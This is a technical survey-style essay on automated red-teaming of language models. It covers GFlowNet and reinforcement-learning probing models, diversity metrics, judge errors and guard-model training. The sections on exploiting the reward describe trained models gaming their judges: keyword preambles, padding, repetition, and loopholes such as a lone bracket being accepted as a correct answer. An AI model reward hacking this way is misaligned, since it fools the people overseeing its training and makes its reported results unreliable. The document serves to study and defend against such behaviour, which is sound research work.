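G(x) = T(x)^(1/β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ).

T(x) is the geometric mean of the toxicity probabilities that the judge gives to several of the target's replies. The other factor is larger for more natural text. β and γ are positive settings that control how sharply the score rises with toxicity and naturalness.

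The training loss for a prompt is

L(x) = [log Z + log π(x) − log G(x)]²,

where Z is a number that the trainer learns along with the probing model's weights. It should end up equal to the sum of G over all possible prompts. For the three kinds of question in the opening example, set β to 1 and leave out naturalness, so that the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and Z is 2. If the probing model asks about pet peeves 45% of the time, the loss for those questions is zero. If it asks about them 90% of the time, the loss is (log 2)², or 0.48, and training makes them less common. Plain reinforcement learning would have kept making them more common.

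However, the probabilities are proportional to toxicity only when β is 1. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 1. At β = 0.1, the formula raises toxicity to the tenth power, and the shares become 76%, 24% and about 0.001%. This distribution is about as narrow as the KL-penalized optimum in the opening table. With γ = 1, the GFlowNet's target probabilities are exactly those that maximize a reward of log T(x) under a KL penalty of weight β.

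The GFlowNet loss applies to any prompt, even one the current probing model would hardly ever write, so the trainer can keep reusing earlier successful prompts and sample new ones at unusually high temperatures. PPO and GRPO train mostly on prompts the probing model has just written, so the kinds it has stopped writing largely drop out of training.

Good values for β and γ were hard to find. Two of the paper's example prompts had almost the same toxicity, but the logarithms of their naturalness scores were −83 and −26, so the shorter one received a much higher total score. The researchers therefore added a stage of supervised training. They collected every prompt from GFlowNet training that met minimum standards for toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tuned the original model on them, weighting each equally. In one test the fine-tuning took about two hours, after nearly 42 hours of GFlowNet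 training.

The extra stage made an enormous difference against targets with safety training. These are the results for probing models trained against the small Gemma chatbot, with Llama Guard supplying the reward and also measuring success:

| Method | Success on the training target | Range on ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model shown five examples | 18.3% | 7.7% to 27.3% |
| Supervised training on existing harmful prompts | 3.9% | 0.2% to 6.3% |
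| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% to 90.8% |
| Curiosity | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then supervised training | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

GFlowNet training alone did worse than showing an untrained model a few examples, and supervised training on existing harmful prompts did worse still. The success of the full method must therefore come from the prompts that the GFlowNet stage found. In this experiment, the GFlowNet was more useful for searching than as a finished probing model. A separate model trained against Llama 2 7B Chat also transferred well, with 65% of its prompts drawing harmful replies from GPT-4o.

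### What changed in 2025 and 2026

GFlowNets can collapse too. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues that when the target model stays fixed, GFlowNets vary their prompts mostly within a few easy kinds of failure. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), Kwon, Baek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to Z, which the trainer has to estimate over an enormous number of possible prompts. A bad estimate distorts the probability that training assigns to every prompt.

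Their solution is to compare prompts in pairs:

L(x₁, x₂) = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(G(x₁)/G(x₂))]².

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. In the earlier example, the loss requires questions about pet peeves and neighbors to occur in a ratio of 9 to 8, whatever the total. The loss is zero for all pairs only when every prompt's probability is proportional to its score, so the ideal probing model is the same as before.

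Kwon and colleagues also ignored pairs with nearly equal scores, since the difference may just reflect randomness in the target's replies. They replaced the naturalness factor with a cut-off. A prompt gets no reward if its least likely tokens are too improbable under a reference model, and otherwise its naturalness doesn't affect the reward. The cut-off blocks gibberish, which toxicity classifiers sometimes score at 0.2 or 0.3, without favoring bland sentences over unusual ones.

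To count distinct successes, they grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted the groups. Each method wrote 1,024 prompts for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small and poorly defended target:

| Method | Successful prompts | Distinct successes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model shown examples | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| Curiosity | 36.8% | 4 |
| Original GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

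PPO's roughly 939 successes included only three different prompts. In a separate comparison, the simplest change to the original GFlowNet, the new cut-off, brought the largest improvement, raising the number of different prompts from 14 to 67 by itself. Comparing pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring nearly equal pairs raised it to 121. The old naturalness factor, which does the same job as a KL penalty, had evidently been a major cause of the narrowing.

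The untrained model's roughly 26 successes fell into 21 groups. If later successes were just as varied, it would need only about 6,500 prompts to match Stable-GFlowNet's 134 groups. On a target this weak, sampling more prompts may take less compute than training.

In *ToxiPrompt* (EACL 2026), Lee and Lee first reward only novelty, measured by both word overlap and embeddings, and use another model to paraphrase the best prompts. In a later stage they add toxicity to the reward, scoring each prompt by the most toxic of several answers from the target. A smaller novelty term and a gradually weakening KL penalty limit the narrowing at that stage.

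They choose which version of the probing model to keep by the harmonic mean of diversity D and toxicity T, 2DT/(D + T). Like a product, it is low whenever either number is low. In the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, plain reinforcement learning scored 0.96 for success and 0.02 for diversity, which would give an ordinary average of 0.49 but a harmonic mean of 0.04.

Against Llama 3.2 1B, ToxiPrompt beat its rivals on both variety and toxicity. Its Self-BLEU, which is lower when prompts are more varied, was 0.03, compared with 0.43 for the GFlowNet method and 0.47 for curiosity. Its toxicity score from Perspective API was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for GFlowNet and 0.16 for curiosity. Three people also rated the harmfulness of 20 replies per method, giving ToxiPrompt an average of 0.85 and the best rival 0.52. But the researchers drew those replies from each method's 30 most harmful, so the ratings don't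 measure how harmful a typical reply was.

The evidence for ToxiPrompt's variety is weaker than the evidence for its toxicity. Lee and Lee report only word-based measures of diversity, and paraphrasing reduces word overlap even when the idea stays the same. Some of their sample prompts also mix languages, which would reduce overlap further. Comparing the prompts' embeddings, or having people count the distinct ideas, would be more informative.

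Adding a diversity reward can also make training fail. Padmakumar and colleagues tried one that favored prompts unlike those of the untrained model. In a run against Qwen3-8B, the reward slightly lowered success on the training goals, but it raised success on unseen goals and made successful prompts more varied than the untrained model's. When they added the same reward to their best setup, which targeted Gemma 3 12B, training collapsed, with success rates close to zero.

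They could not explain the failure and had the computing budget for only one run of each kind. Their design had an obvious weakness, though, because it compared each new prompt with a fixed set that the untrained model had written beforehand. A probing model could therefore earn the diversity reward by writing one unusual prompt over and over. Hong and colleagues avoid this by comparing each prompt with everything written so far. The balance between the two rewards may also have contributed. The paper's appendix lists a reward of only 0.2 for success in these runs, and the diversity term was weighted equally, so strange prompts could have earned more reward than effective ones.

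### What diversity scores measure

All these comparisons rely on diversity scores, which don't always match how varied the prompts look to people. Beutel and colleagues found the prompts from their curiosity runs "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite seemingly high scores. Even prompts with different goals often shared a format, such as a request for a satirical opinion piece.

Embeddings are poor at detecting repeated tactics because they mostly reflect the topic. Song and colleagues measured this with prompts for 50 harmful goals. Two prompts with the same goal and the same tactic had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Changing only the tactic lowered it to 0.65, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.35. A different embedding model and a different list of tactics gave the same pattern. A probing model that applies one template to 50 topics can therefore score as more varied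 than one that tries 50 tactics on a single topic. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also notes that distance between embeddings does not guarantee different styles of attack or different kinds of harm.

Averaging over pairs can also hide repetition. Suppose a set of 100 prompts contains 50 copies of one question and 50 copies of an unrelated one, with a distance of 1 between the two questions. The average distance over all pairs is about 0.5. A set of 100 different questions, each at a distance of 0.3 from all the others, scores only 0.3. Counting groups would correctly rank the second set higher if the threshold for belonging to the same group is below 0.3. With a higher threshold, all 100 questions would count as one group. Kwon and colleagues' figure of 134 depends on such a threshold, although their method stayed ahead when they varied the threshold.

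Some of the apparent narrowing was probably an effect of prompt length. Before any training, Tava found an average distance of about 0.25 among the shortest prompts and 0.20 among the longest, so longer prompts look more alike. Training made the prompts up to twice as long. After training, 61–63% of the original distance remained, or 68–72% when Tava compared prompts of similar length.

Diversity scores also depend on whether failed prompts count. The untrained model in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment had the highest diversity, but 99% of its prompts failed. Hong and colleagues measure diversity only among prompts whose replies pass a toxicity threshold, and they use random samples of 100 to keep the number of passing prompts from affecting the score. Even so, plain reinforcement learning got a high diversity score in one of their tests when only a few of its prompts passed the higher thresholds.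 Reports of diversity should therefore include the number of successful prompts.

Kwon and colleagues also tested coverage without embeddings. They fine-tuned the target to refuse the prompts found by one method, then attacked it with another method's prompts. After training on the original GFlowNet's prompts, the target still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, it failed on only 0.03% of the original's. This is better evidence of broader coverage than a distance score because it depends on the target's behavior. The test needs a check that the target still answers harmless questions, since a model that refused everything would also appear to have learned from very diverse prompts.

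## How the probing model exploits its reward

Success rates, diversity scores and coverage tests all start from a judge's verdict that some reply was a failure. The verdict can be wrong, and even when it is right, the failure may not be one that the tester cares about. A prompt that earns full reward can have led to any of four outcomes:

- The target failed in a new way.
- The target failed in a way that earlier prompts had already exposed. After collapse, nearly every success is of this kind.
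- The target failed, but not in the way the tester wanted. It may have insulted somebody when the goal was to get advice on fraud, or merely quoted toxic text that the prompt supplied.
- The reply was harmless, and the judge flagged it by mistake.

Of the four outcomes, only a judge error is a false finding. But all four count equally toward the success rate, and they earn the same reward unless the trainer adds something to distinguish them.

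Training easily finds shortcuts, such as getting the target to quote the prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a prompt-injection experiment in which the attacking model quickly learned that repeating a string many times made the target more likely to echo it. Li and colleagues' first round of training also produced prompts that relied on repetition. To counter this, they lowered the reward in each later round for prompts that the earlier probing models would often have written. In a test on ordinary web text, the second round produced prompts that began with a table of relevant facts instead. These were less effective, with an average log-probability score of −1.41 compared with −0.92 for the first round.

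### Rare failures and common mistakes

Suppose a tester sends 100,000 prompts to a target that gives a toxic reply to 0.5% of them. The judge catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 toxic replies | 450 | 50 |
| 99,500 harmless replies | 1,990 | 97,510 |

The judge classifies about 98% of the replies correctly, but only 450 of the 2,440 it flags, or 18%, are actually toxic. Because there are 199 harmless replies for every toxic one, a 2% error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The measured success rate is therefore 2.44%, nearly five times the true rate.

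Human labels led to a similar result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected replies from four open models to 100 harmful requests under five kinds of attack. People then labeled 6,642 of the replies that an automatic judge had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful. (The text prints 78% next to that count, but it also reports that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises, which fits 22%.) The labelers used a broad definition of harm that included partial compliance, even if the information in the reply was wrong. The 22% depends on this mix of models and attacks, so it is not an error rate for judges in general.

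### Why training makes it worse

If the judge had the same error rates for every kind of prompt, training would cope quite well. A kind of prompt that causes real failures at a rate α would earn an average reward of

0.9α + 0.02(1 − α) = 0.02 + 0.88α,

which rises with α. The measured success rates would be off, but the prompts that cause the most real failures would still earn the most.

The probing model can exploit its reward when the judge is much less accurate on some replies than on others. Suppose one kind of prompt causes no real failures but draws a style of joke that the judge wrongly flags 60% of the time. Another kind causes real failures 30% of the time, and the judge makes only its usual mistakes on the replies. The joke prompts earn 0.60 on average and the useful prompts earn 0.284, so training favors the joke prompts even though they reveal no real failures in the target.

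*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum. The judge's score is

J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the score the reply deserves, B is the judge's bias towards certain features, and ε is random noise. Noise averages out over many replies. Bias does not, and the paper defines reward hacking as a rise in the average of B during training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a simple case from outside red teaming. A judge of written explanations gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and an automatic optimizer responded by putting a stock preamble full of them in front of every explanation. This added nothing of substance but raised the score.

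How much harm the bias does depends on how far training goes. Suppose that at the start, 90% of prompts are ordinary questions with no real failures and 2% false alarms, 9% are the useful prompts, and 1% are the joke prompts. The earlier formula for the ideal probing model then gives these results for different weights β on the KL penalty:

| β | Joke prompts | Measured success | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
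| Before training | 1% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 24% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 43% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 59% | 0.5% |

Real failures triple and then almost disappear, while the measured success rate keeps rising. A tester who looked only at the reward would choose the last row, which is the worst. Researchers had already seen this pattern in chatbot training. *RubricArmor* cites a 2023 result by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that raising the score from a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a "gold" reward model that stood in for the true objective.

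### Which mistakes training finds

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a model trained against it will not find them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one the model would find first. They trained a small model on math problems with GRPO, using only a language model to judge whether its answers were right. Some language models used this way accept a lone bracket, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, as a correct answer.

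Their prediction, which they call exposure, is

(how often the model produces a pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it).

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In the joke example, the useful prompts start with an exposure of 0.09 × 0.284 = 0.026 (counting real successes too) and the joke prompts with 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, so training should reinforce the useful prompts first. But in six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first, so early results can be misleading.

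Several of their other findings matter for testing:

- Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, and GRPO gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.
- A more accurate judge was not always safer. On hard problems, one with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 fell to exploitation in all three runs, while the model it was built from, with 0.933, did so in one.
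- Blocking the exploited pattern with a rule delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 training steps in the two runs where the researchers tried it. Then the model found another pattern.

The result on hard problems is worrying for anyone testing a well-defended chatbot. When real successes are rare, a false alarm from the judge may be the only apparent success in its group, so it gets a large advantage. As the target gets safer, a larger share of the training signal therefore comes from the judge's mistakes.

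These results call for caution, though, because the model almost never produced the patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses) and the researchers had to plant them in its fine-tuning data. Three runs without the planted patterns showed no exploitation. The model also wrote the text that the judge read, whereas a probing model has to get the target to write it. The probing model therefore has less control over the exact wording, which may make such exploits harder to find.

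### Missing the goal

The clearest evidence from a trained probing model concerns failures that do not match the goal. Beutel and colleagues scored the replies from their GPT-4 Turbo experiment with both the moderation classifier and a yes-or-no question specific to each goal.

| Method | Success by moderation classifier | Success by the goal's question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0 |
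| Curiosity | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The zero for plain reinforcement learning is weak evidence against that method, because its reward did not include the goals. The last three rows are more informative. For those methods, the goal's question supplied half of the success score, yet few replies met the goal. The feedback between attempts may have contributed, because the trainer reported success to the probing model whenever the reward passed 0.1. A moderation score just above 0.2 was enough for that, even if the reply had nothing to do with the goal.

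We can't tell from these scores how many of the successes were judge errors. When the classifier flags a reply that fails the goal's question, the reply may contain real abuse on another subject, or it may be harmless text that was misclassified. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that a probing model can get credit for fooling the grader instead of getting the target to misbehave. They saw some anecdotal evidence that narrower questions reduce this, but call it an open problem.

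### Padding

The same researchers added a length term because padding raised measured diversity. It multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the prompt's length L:

t = min(max(L − 100, 0), 100) / 100,

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(10(t − 0.5))).

The length factor is about 1 up to a length of 100, 0.75 at 150, and about 0.5 from 200 onward. This discourages padding but does not rule it out. If padding raises the diversity term from 0.2 to 0.5, the product of the two terms rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so the padded prompt still gets a higher reward. Padding beyond 200 brings no further penalty. A lower minimum factor would prevent this exploit, but it could also leave the whole reward stuck near zero.

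### One detector or many questions

Padmakumar and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with one goal at a time and a garak detector as the reward. The probing model exploited its reward more in these than in their main experiment. The goals concerned malware, data leaks and control codes for computer terminals rather than toxicity, but the exploits would work with any crude judge.

The malware detector checks only for code, so the probing model learned to ask vaguely for a security-related script. The target wrote some code, and the prompt earned full reward. The probing model also copied the example prompt from the instructions instead of finding a new one.

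The researchers credit the lack of significant exploitation in the main experiment to its detailed instructions and variety of questions. This is plausible, because a trick that works on one question is less likely to work on questions about 15 different goals. But the two experiments differed in the number of goals, the kind of judge and the instructions, so the cause is uncertain. The researchers also checked for exploitation by reading examples rather than counting cases, and could have missed subtle mistakes by the judge.

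The code that the malware detector missed was often in Python. A probing model trained on that detector would learn to avoid Python, even if the target were especially likely to write malware in it.

### How fast the errors grow

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a language-model judge's mistakes change as another model trains against it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger judges from different companies check the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and counted how many all three rejected.

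With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Using the stronger GPT-OSS-120B instead kept the share between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Before training, GPT-4o mini's false-positive rate was two to four times that of GPT-OSS-120B. During training, it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B. These figures use slightly different definitions, but they suggest that a judge's error rate on ordinary replies understates how often it will err once a model is trained against it.

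Some attacks exploit a judge's errors without training a model. Best-of-N sampling repeatedly varies a request and samples replies, up to 10,000 times in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, then picks the reply that the judge scores as most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in 100. In one of the paper's comparisons, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

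The study also compared two versions of an attack that searches for text to add to a request, only one of which used a judge's feedback during the search. A separate judge, JailJudge, then tried to distinguish harmful from harmless replies by Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, JailJudge scored 0.64 on replies to the version without feedback and 0.48 on replies to the version with it. This is consistent with the idea that optimizing against one judge also produces replies that confuse another, but it is a single comparison on one target.

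Other results in the study do not show errors growing. As the attacks progressed, the replies that people labeled became neither more harmful nor easier to judge. People labeled only flagged replies, so late successes were about as unreliable as early ones, though the attacks may still have been finding real failures.

### What each safeguard costs

No single change to the training blocks every exploit, and each has a price:

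| Design choice | Exploit it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the judge only the reply | Toxic prompts that raise the score by themselves | The judge misses replies that are toxic only in context and cannot see quoting |
| Require several judges to agree | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | More computing, and fewer real failures earn a reward |
| Ask a narrow question for each goal | Failures that miss the goal | Rewards are rarer, and each goal needs its own question |
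| Strengthen the KL penalty | Gibberish and other text that the reference model rarely writes | Unusual prompts that expose real failures also become rarer |
| Limit the prompt's length | Padding | The probing model misses failures that need long prompts |
| Stop training early | Exploits that take over late | The probing model misses real failures that take longer to find |

A judge that scores the reply without the prompt can't distinguish an insult the target wrote from one it copied. Before scoring, the trainer can remove any text in the reply that also appears in the prompt, but this would still miss paraphrases.

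Combining judges has limited benefit. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 60% of the replies to the joke prompts, have their usual error rates on the useful prompts, and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would raise the joke prompts' reward from 0.60 to 0.65, because each judge is wrong about these replies more often than right. Even requiring all three to agree would only lower the reward to 0.216, about the same as the 0.219 for the useful prompts.

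Real judges also share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, averaging the scores of several judges did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same types of error, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion, in almost the same proportions.

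That mistake accounted for 33% of the incorrect credits. An easy improvement is to limit each narrow question to one thing. If a question asks whether a reply insults the user and threatens violence, the judge may answer "yes" to an insult alone. Asking two separate questions and requiring a "yes" to both makes this less likely.

The definition can also be wrong even when the judge applies it correctly. In the medical experiment with the stronger judge, the three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and little of it penalized errors or irrelevance. Judging toxicity only by whether a reply contains a slur has the same weakness, because a reply explaining why the word is offensive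 would also count as toxic.

Another option is to remove a random subset of the criteria at each training step, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same few every time. This should help against a trick that works on one criterion, but not against one that works on all of them. It also makes the reward noisier.

Adding terms to the reward can create new problems, because the probing model can earn each term without finding a failure. In *Auto-RT*, Liu and colleagues observe that when successes are rare, training shifts from finding failures to earning the other terms. Multiplying the terms together, as Beutel and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

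### Deciding when to stop

In the joke example, a β of 0.15 gave the most real failures of the values shown, but a tester who saw only the reward would not have known that. It is similarly hard to tell from the reward when to stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations. The model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

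The researchers propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. While this gap is shrinking, the model is still learning what the rubric requires. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger judges scored the model highest. This signal might work less well for a probing model, whose success also depends on how the target replies.

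The right time to stop training can differ between goals. In Padmakumar and colleagues' single-goal experiments, success at eliciting malware peaked after three passes over the training data, while the other two goals benefited from more training. The same kind of detector supplied the reward and measured success, so some of the later gains may have come from the probing model exploiting the detector.

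### Auditing the results

The tester can begin an audit before training by sampling prompts from the starting model, sorting them into types, and having people check the replies that the judge flags. Each type's exposure is its frequency multiplied by its false-alarm rate. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples per starting model for each of their two sets of problems, about 5% of the responses in one training run. The calculation covers only types of prompt that already occur, so the tester has to repeat it as training goes on.

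During training, a held-out judge should also score the replies that the training judge scores. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is simply stricter, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap suggests exploitation, especially if the held-out judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises.

The gap between the judges can also widen when the failures are real, for example if the probing model learns to elicit a kind of sarcastic abuse that the held-out judge does not recognize. The tester should therefore read the replies on which the judges disagree. The tester should also avoid using the held-out judge to choose which version of the probing model to keep, because this tends to select a version that benefits from that judge's mistakes.

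Next, people should read a random sample of the flagged replies. In the base-rate example, they might read 200 of the 2,440 and find 37 real failures. The judge's estimated precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is then 18.5%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the measured success rate by the precision, which here gives 2.44% × 0.185 = 0.45%. A full correction also divides by the share of real failures that the judge catches. If that share is 90%, the result is the true rate of 0.5%.

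The share of real failures that the judge catches is much harder to estimate. Only 50 of the 97,560 unflagged replies are real failures, so a random sample of 200 would probably contain none. Sampling mainly from replies that the judge nearly flagged, or that another judge flagged, is more efficient. The readers should not know which replies the judge flagged. They should also label each real failure as new, repeated or off goal, because correcting for precision cannot show which it is.

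If the tester uses some of the labels to improve the judge, the final check needs labels that were not used for this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set its developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

Researchers should also resend each successful prompt to the target several times. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 5% chance of drawing a toxic reply. If each is tried once, about 50 will succeed, and those 50 will look completely reliable when listed on their own. When they are sent again, only about 5% of the new replies will be toxic. Resampling does not correct judge errors, because a judge that misclassifies a style of joke will probably do so again, so people should check some of the new replies too.

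Finally, the tester can send the same prompts to a safe control target and have people confirm that its replies are harmless. Every success the judge reports on the control is then a false alarm. If the joke prompts have a success rate of 60% on the real target and 55% on the control, most of the 60% is likely to be the judge's mistakes. A control that refuses everything would be a poor choice, because refusals are easy to judge. Even a good control gives only a rough estimate, since judges are more accurate on some models' replies than on others'. On direct requests, one classifier in *A Coin Flip for Safety* correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

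In a more demanding version of this test, the tester trains a new probing model against the control, which requires a second training run. The control has no real failures to find, so if the probing model's success rate rises and people confirm that the replies are still harmless, it is learning to exploit the judge. The tester can use its prompts to identify the judge's mistakes and fix them before training against the real target again.

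## Training a detector instead of a generator

A judge that mislabels replies can also be retrained. The algorithms that train a probing model to write prompts can also train a guard model to label text. The reward is simpler to define because the guard only has to give the right label.

### A reward for the right verdict

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, trained a guard model this way, starting from the 7-billion-parameter chatbot Qwen2.5. Each training step works like this:

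1. The guard receives a list of forbidden categories and a text, which is either a user's prompt or a prompt with its reply.
2. It writes out its reasoning and ends with "safe" or "unsafe". It does this four times for each text.
3. A short program compares each verdict with the label in the dataset.
4. GRPO makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely.

RSafe's reward is αf + (1 − α)a, where f is 1 if the output follows the required format, and a is 1 if the verdict is also correct. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. If α = 0.1 and a group of four outputs has two that are correct, one that is wrong and one that is malformed, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0. RSafe subtracts the group mean of 0.525 without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.475, +0.475, −0.425 and −0.525.

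For a bare label with no reasoning, this would be an odd way to train. Let p be the probability that the guard gives the correct label. Supervised training raises log p, while a right-or-wrong reward raises p, and

∇p = p ∇log p.

If the guard is badly wrong about a text and gives the correct label a probability p of 0.05, the reinforcement learning update is on average 20 times smaller than the supervised one. With four attempts, the chance that any is correct is only about 19%. The argument for reinforcement learning is that it can train the guard's reasoning from labels alone. Datasets come with labels but rarely with good explanations.

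Other guard models differ in how they use supervised training and reinforcement learning. *ProGuard* (2025) skips supervised training because imitating a teacher's explanations limits the variety of the reasoning. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) starts with supervised training, then uses GRPO with a reward for correct format, accuracy and brevity. *MrGuard* (2025) combines GRPO with a curriculum to cover several languages.

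### Is it better than supervised training?

The usual score for a guard model is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of toxic texts the model catches. Over six tests, RSafe's average F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model before reinforcement learning. The gain varied widely between tests. F1 rose from 0.758 to 0.764 on OpenAI's moderation test and from 0.374 to 0.816 on XSTest, which is built around harmless requests that look dangerous.

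RSafe was trained on about 10,000 examples. Its average F1 was 0.82, the same as that of GuardReasoner, a guard model trained on about 127,000 examples with written reasoning. That suggests reinforcement learning needs less data, but the two started from different models, and Zheng, Ji and colleagues did not run ordinary supervised training on their 10,000 examples.

In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison. They varied the list of forbidden categories during training and also rewarded the guard for naming the right category. They trained their supervised baseline on 1,383 explanations that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the correct answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts on datasets whose policies appeared in training ("familiar") and on other datasets ("new").

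| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, familiar | Qwen2.5 7B, new | Qwen3 8B, familiar | Qwen3 8B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 92.7 |
| Supervised only | 81.9 | 90.2 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| RSafe's method | 84.2 | 91.6 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| GRPO only | 82.3 | 91.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 85.7 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 93.1 |

The combination did best in every column. But on Qwen3, the stronger starting model, GRPO alone made almost no difference on familiar policies and slightly lowered accuracy on new ones. Even the combination gained only 0.4 points there. The supervised baseline saw only a small sample of the training data, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from more examples.

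GRPO also had a side effect. A quarter of the outputs from RSafe's method on Qwen3 mixed English and Chinese, because a reward for the verdict doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning. Li, Zeng and colleagues penalized this, but the rate came close to zero only with the supervised start.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on reasoning. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on GuardReasoner's data, once with the written reasoning and once with only the labels. Its F1 score, out of 100, was 81.35 with the reasoning and 81.42 without it. A different kind of model with 395 million parameters, which reads the text once and outputs a label, scored 82.90. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of texts, so most of the reasoning seems to justify a decision already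 made.

This experiment used supervised training, so reasoning learned through GRPO could still be more useful. But the experiment sets a baseline that is hard to beat. The small model still scored 81.43 with a quarter of the data, which weakens the argument that only reinforcement learning can work with few examples. The advantage of GRPO over plain supervised training for guard models is unproven until somebody trains the same model on the same labels with both methods.

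### A generator that looks for the detector's mistakes

Fixed datasets run out of hard examples. In the two-player version, a second model, the generator, writes new ones. Unlike a probing model, the generator has no target chatbot and directly writes the text that the detector has to label.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built a guard model called DuoGuard like this. The generator receives a seed text x with a known label y, and writes a new text x̃, often in another language, that is supposed to deserve the same label. The objective is

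min over θ, max over φ: E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref).

Here θ stands for the detector's weights and φ for the generator's. The generator is trained to increase the detector's loss, which is higher when the detector gives the intended label a lower probability. For a text meant to be toxic, the loss is 0.11 if the detector gives toxicity a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%. The detector is then trained to reduce the same loss.

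The generator writes eight texts per seed, and the researchers add those that the detector mislabels to the detector's training data. They retrain the detector from scratch and update the generator with direct preference optimization, preferring texts that fooled the detector over texts that did not. They prove that the game converges to an equilibrium if β is large enough, but they used 0.01, which is far too small to meet that condition.

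The seed data contained about 2.1 million texts, 81% of them in English and the rest in French, Spanish and German. These are average F1 scores over six tests:

| Guard model | Parameters | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 43.1 | 36.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 74.9 | 71.9 |

The result is impressive for such a small model, but we can learn little from it about the game. DuoGuard had trained on the training portions of two of the six tests. Its average English lead over the bigger Llama Guard was 11.5 points, but this falls to about 5 without the test where it had its largest lead, 43 points. Llama Guard scored higher on two of the other tests.

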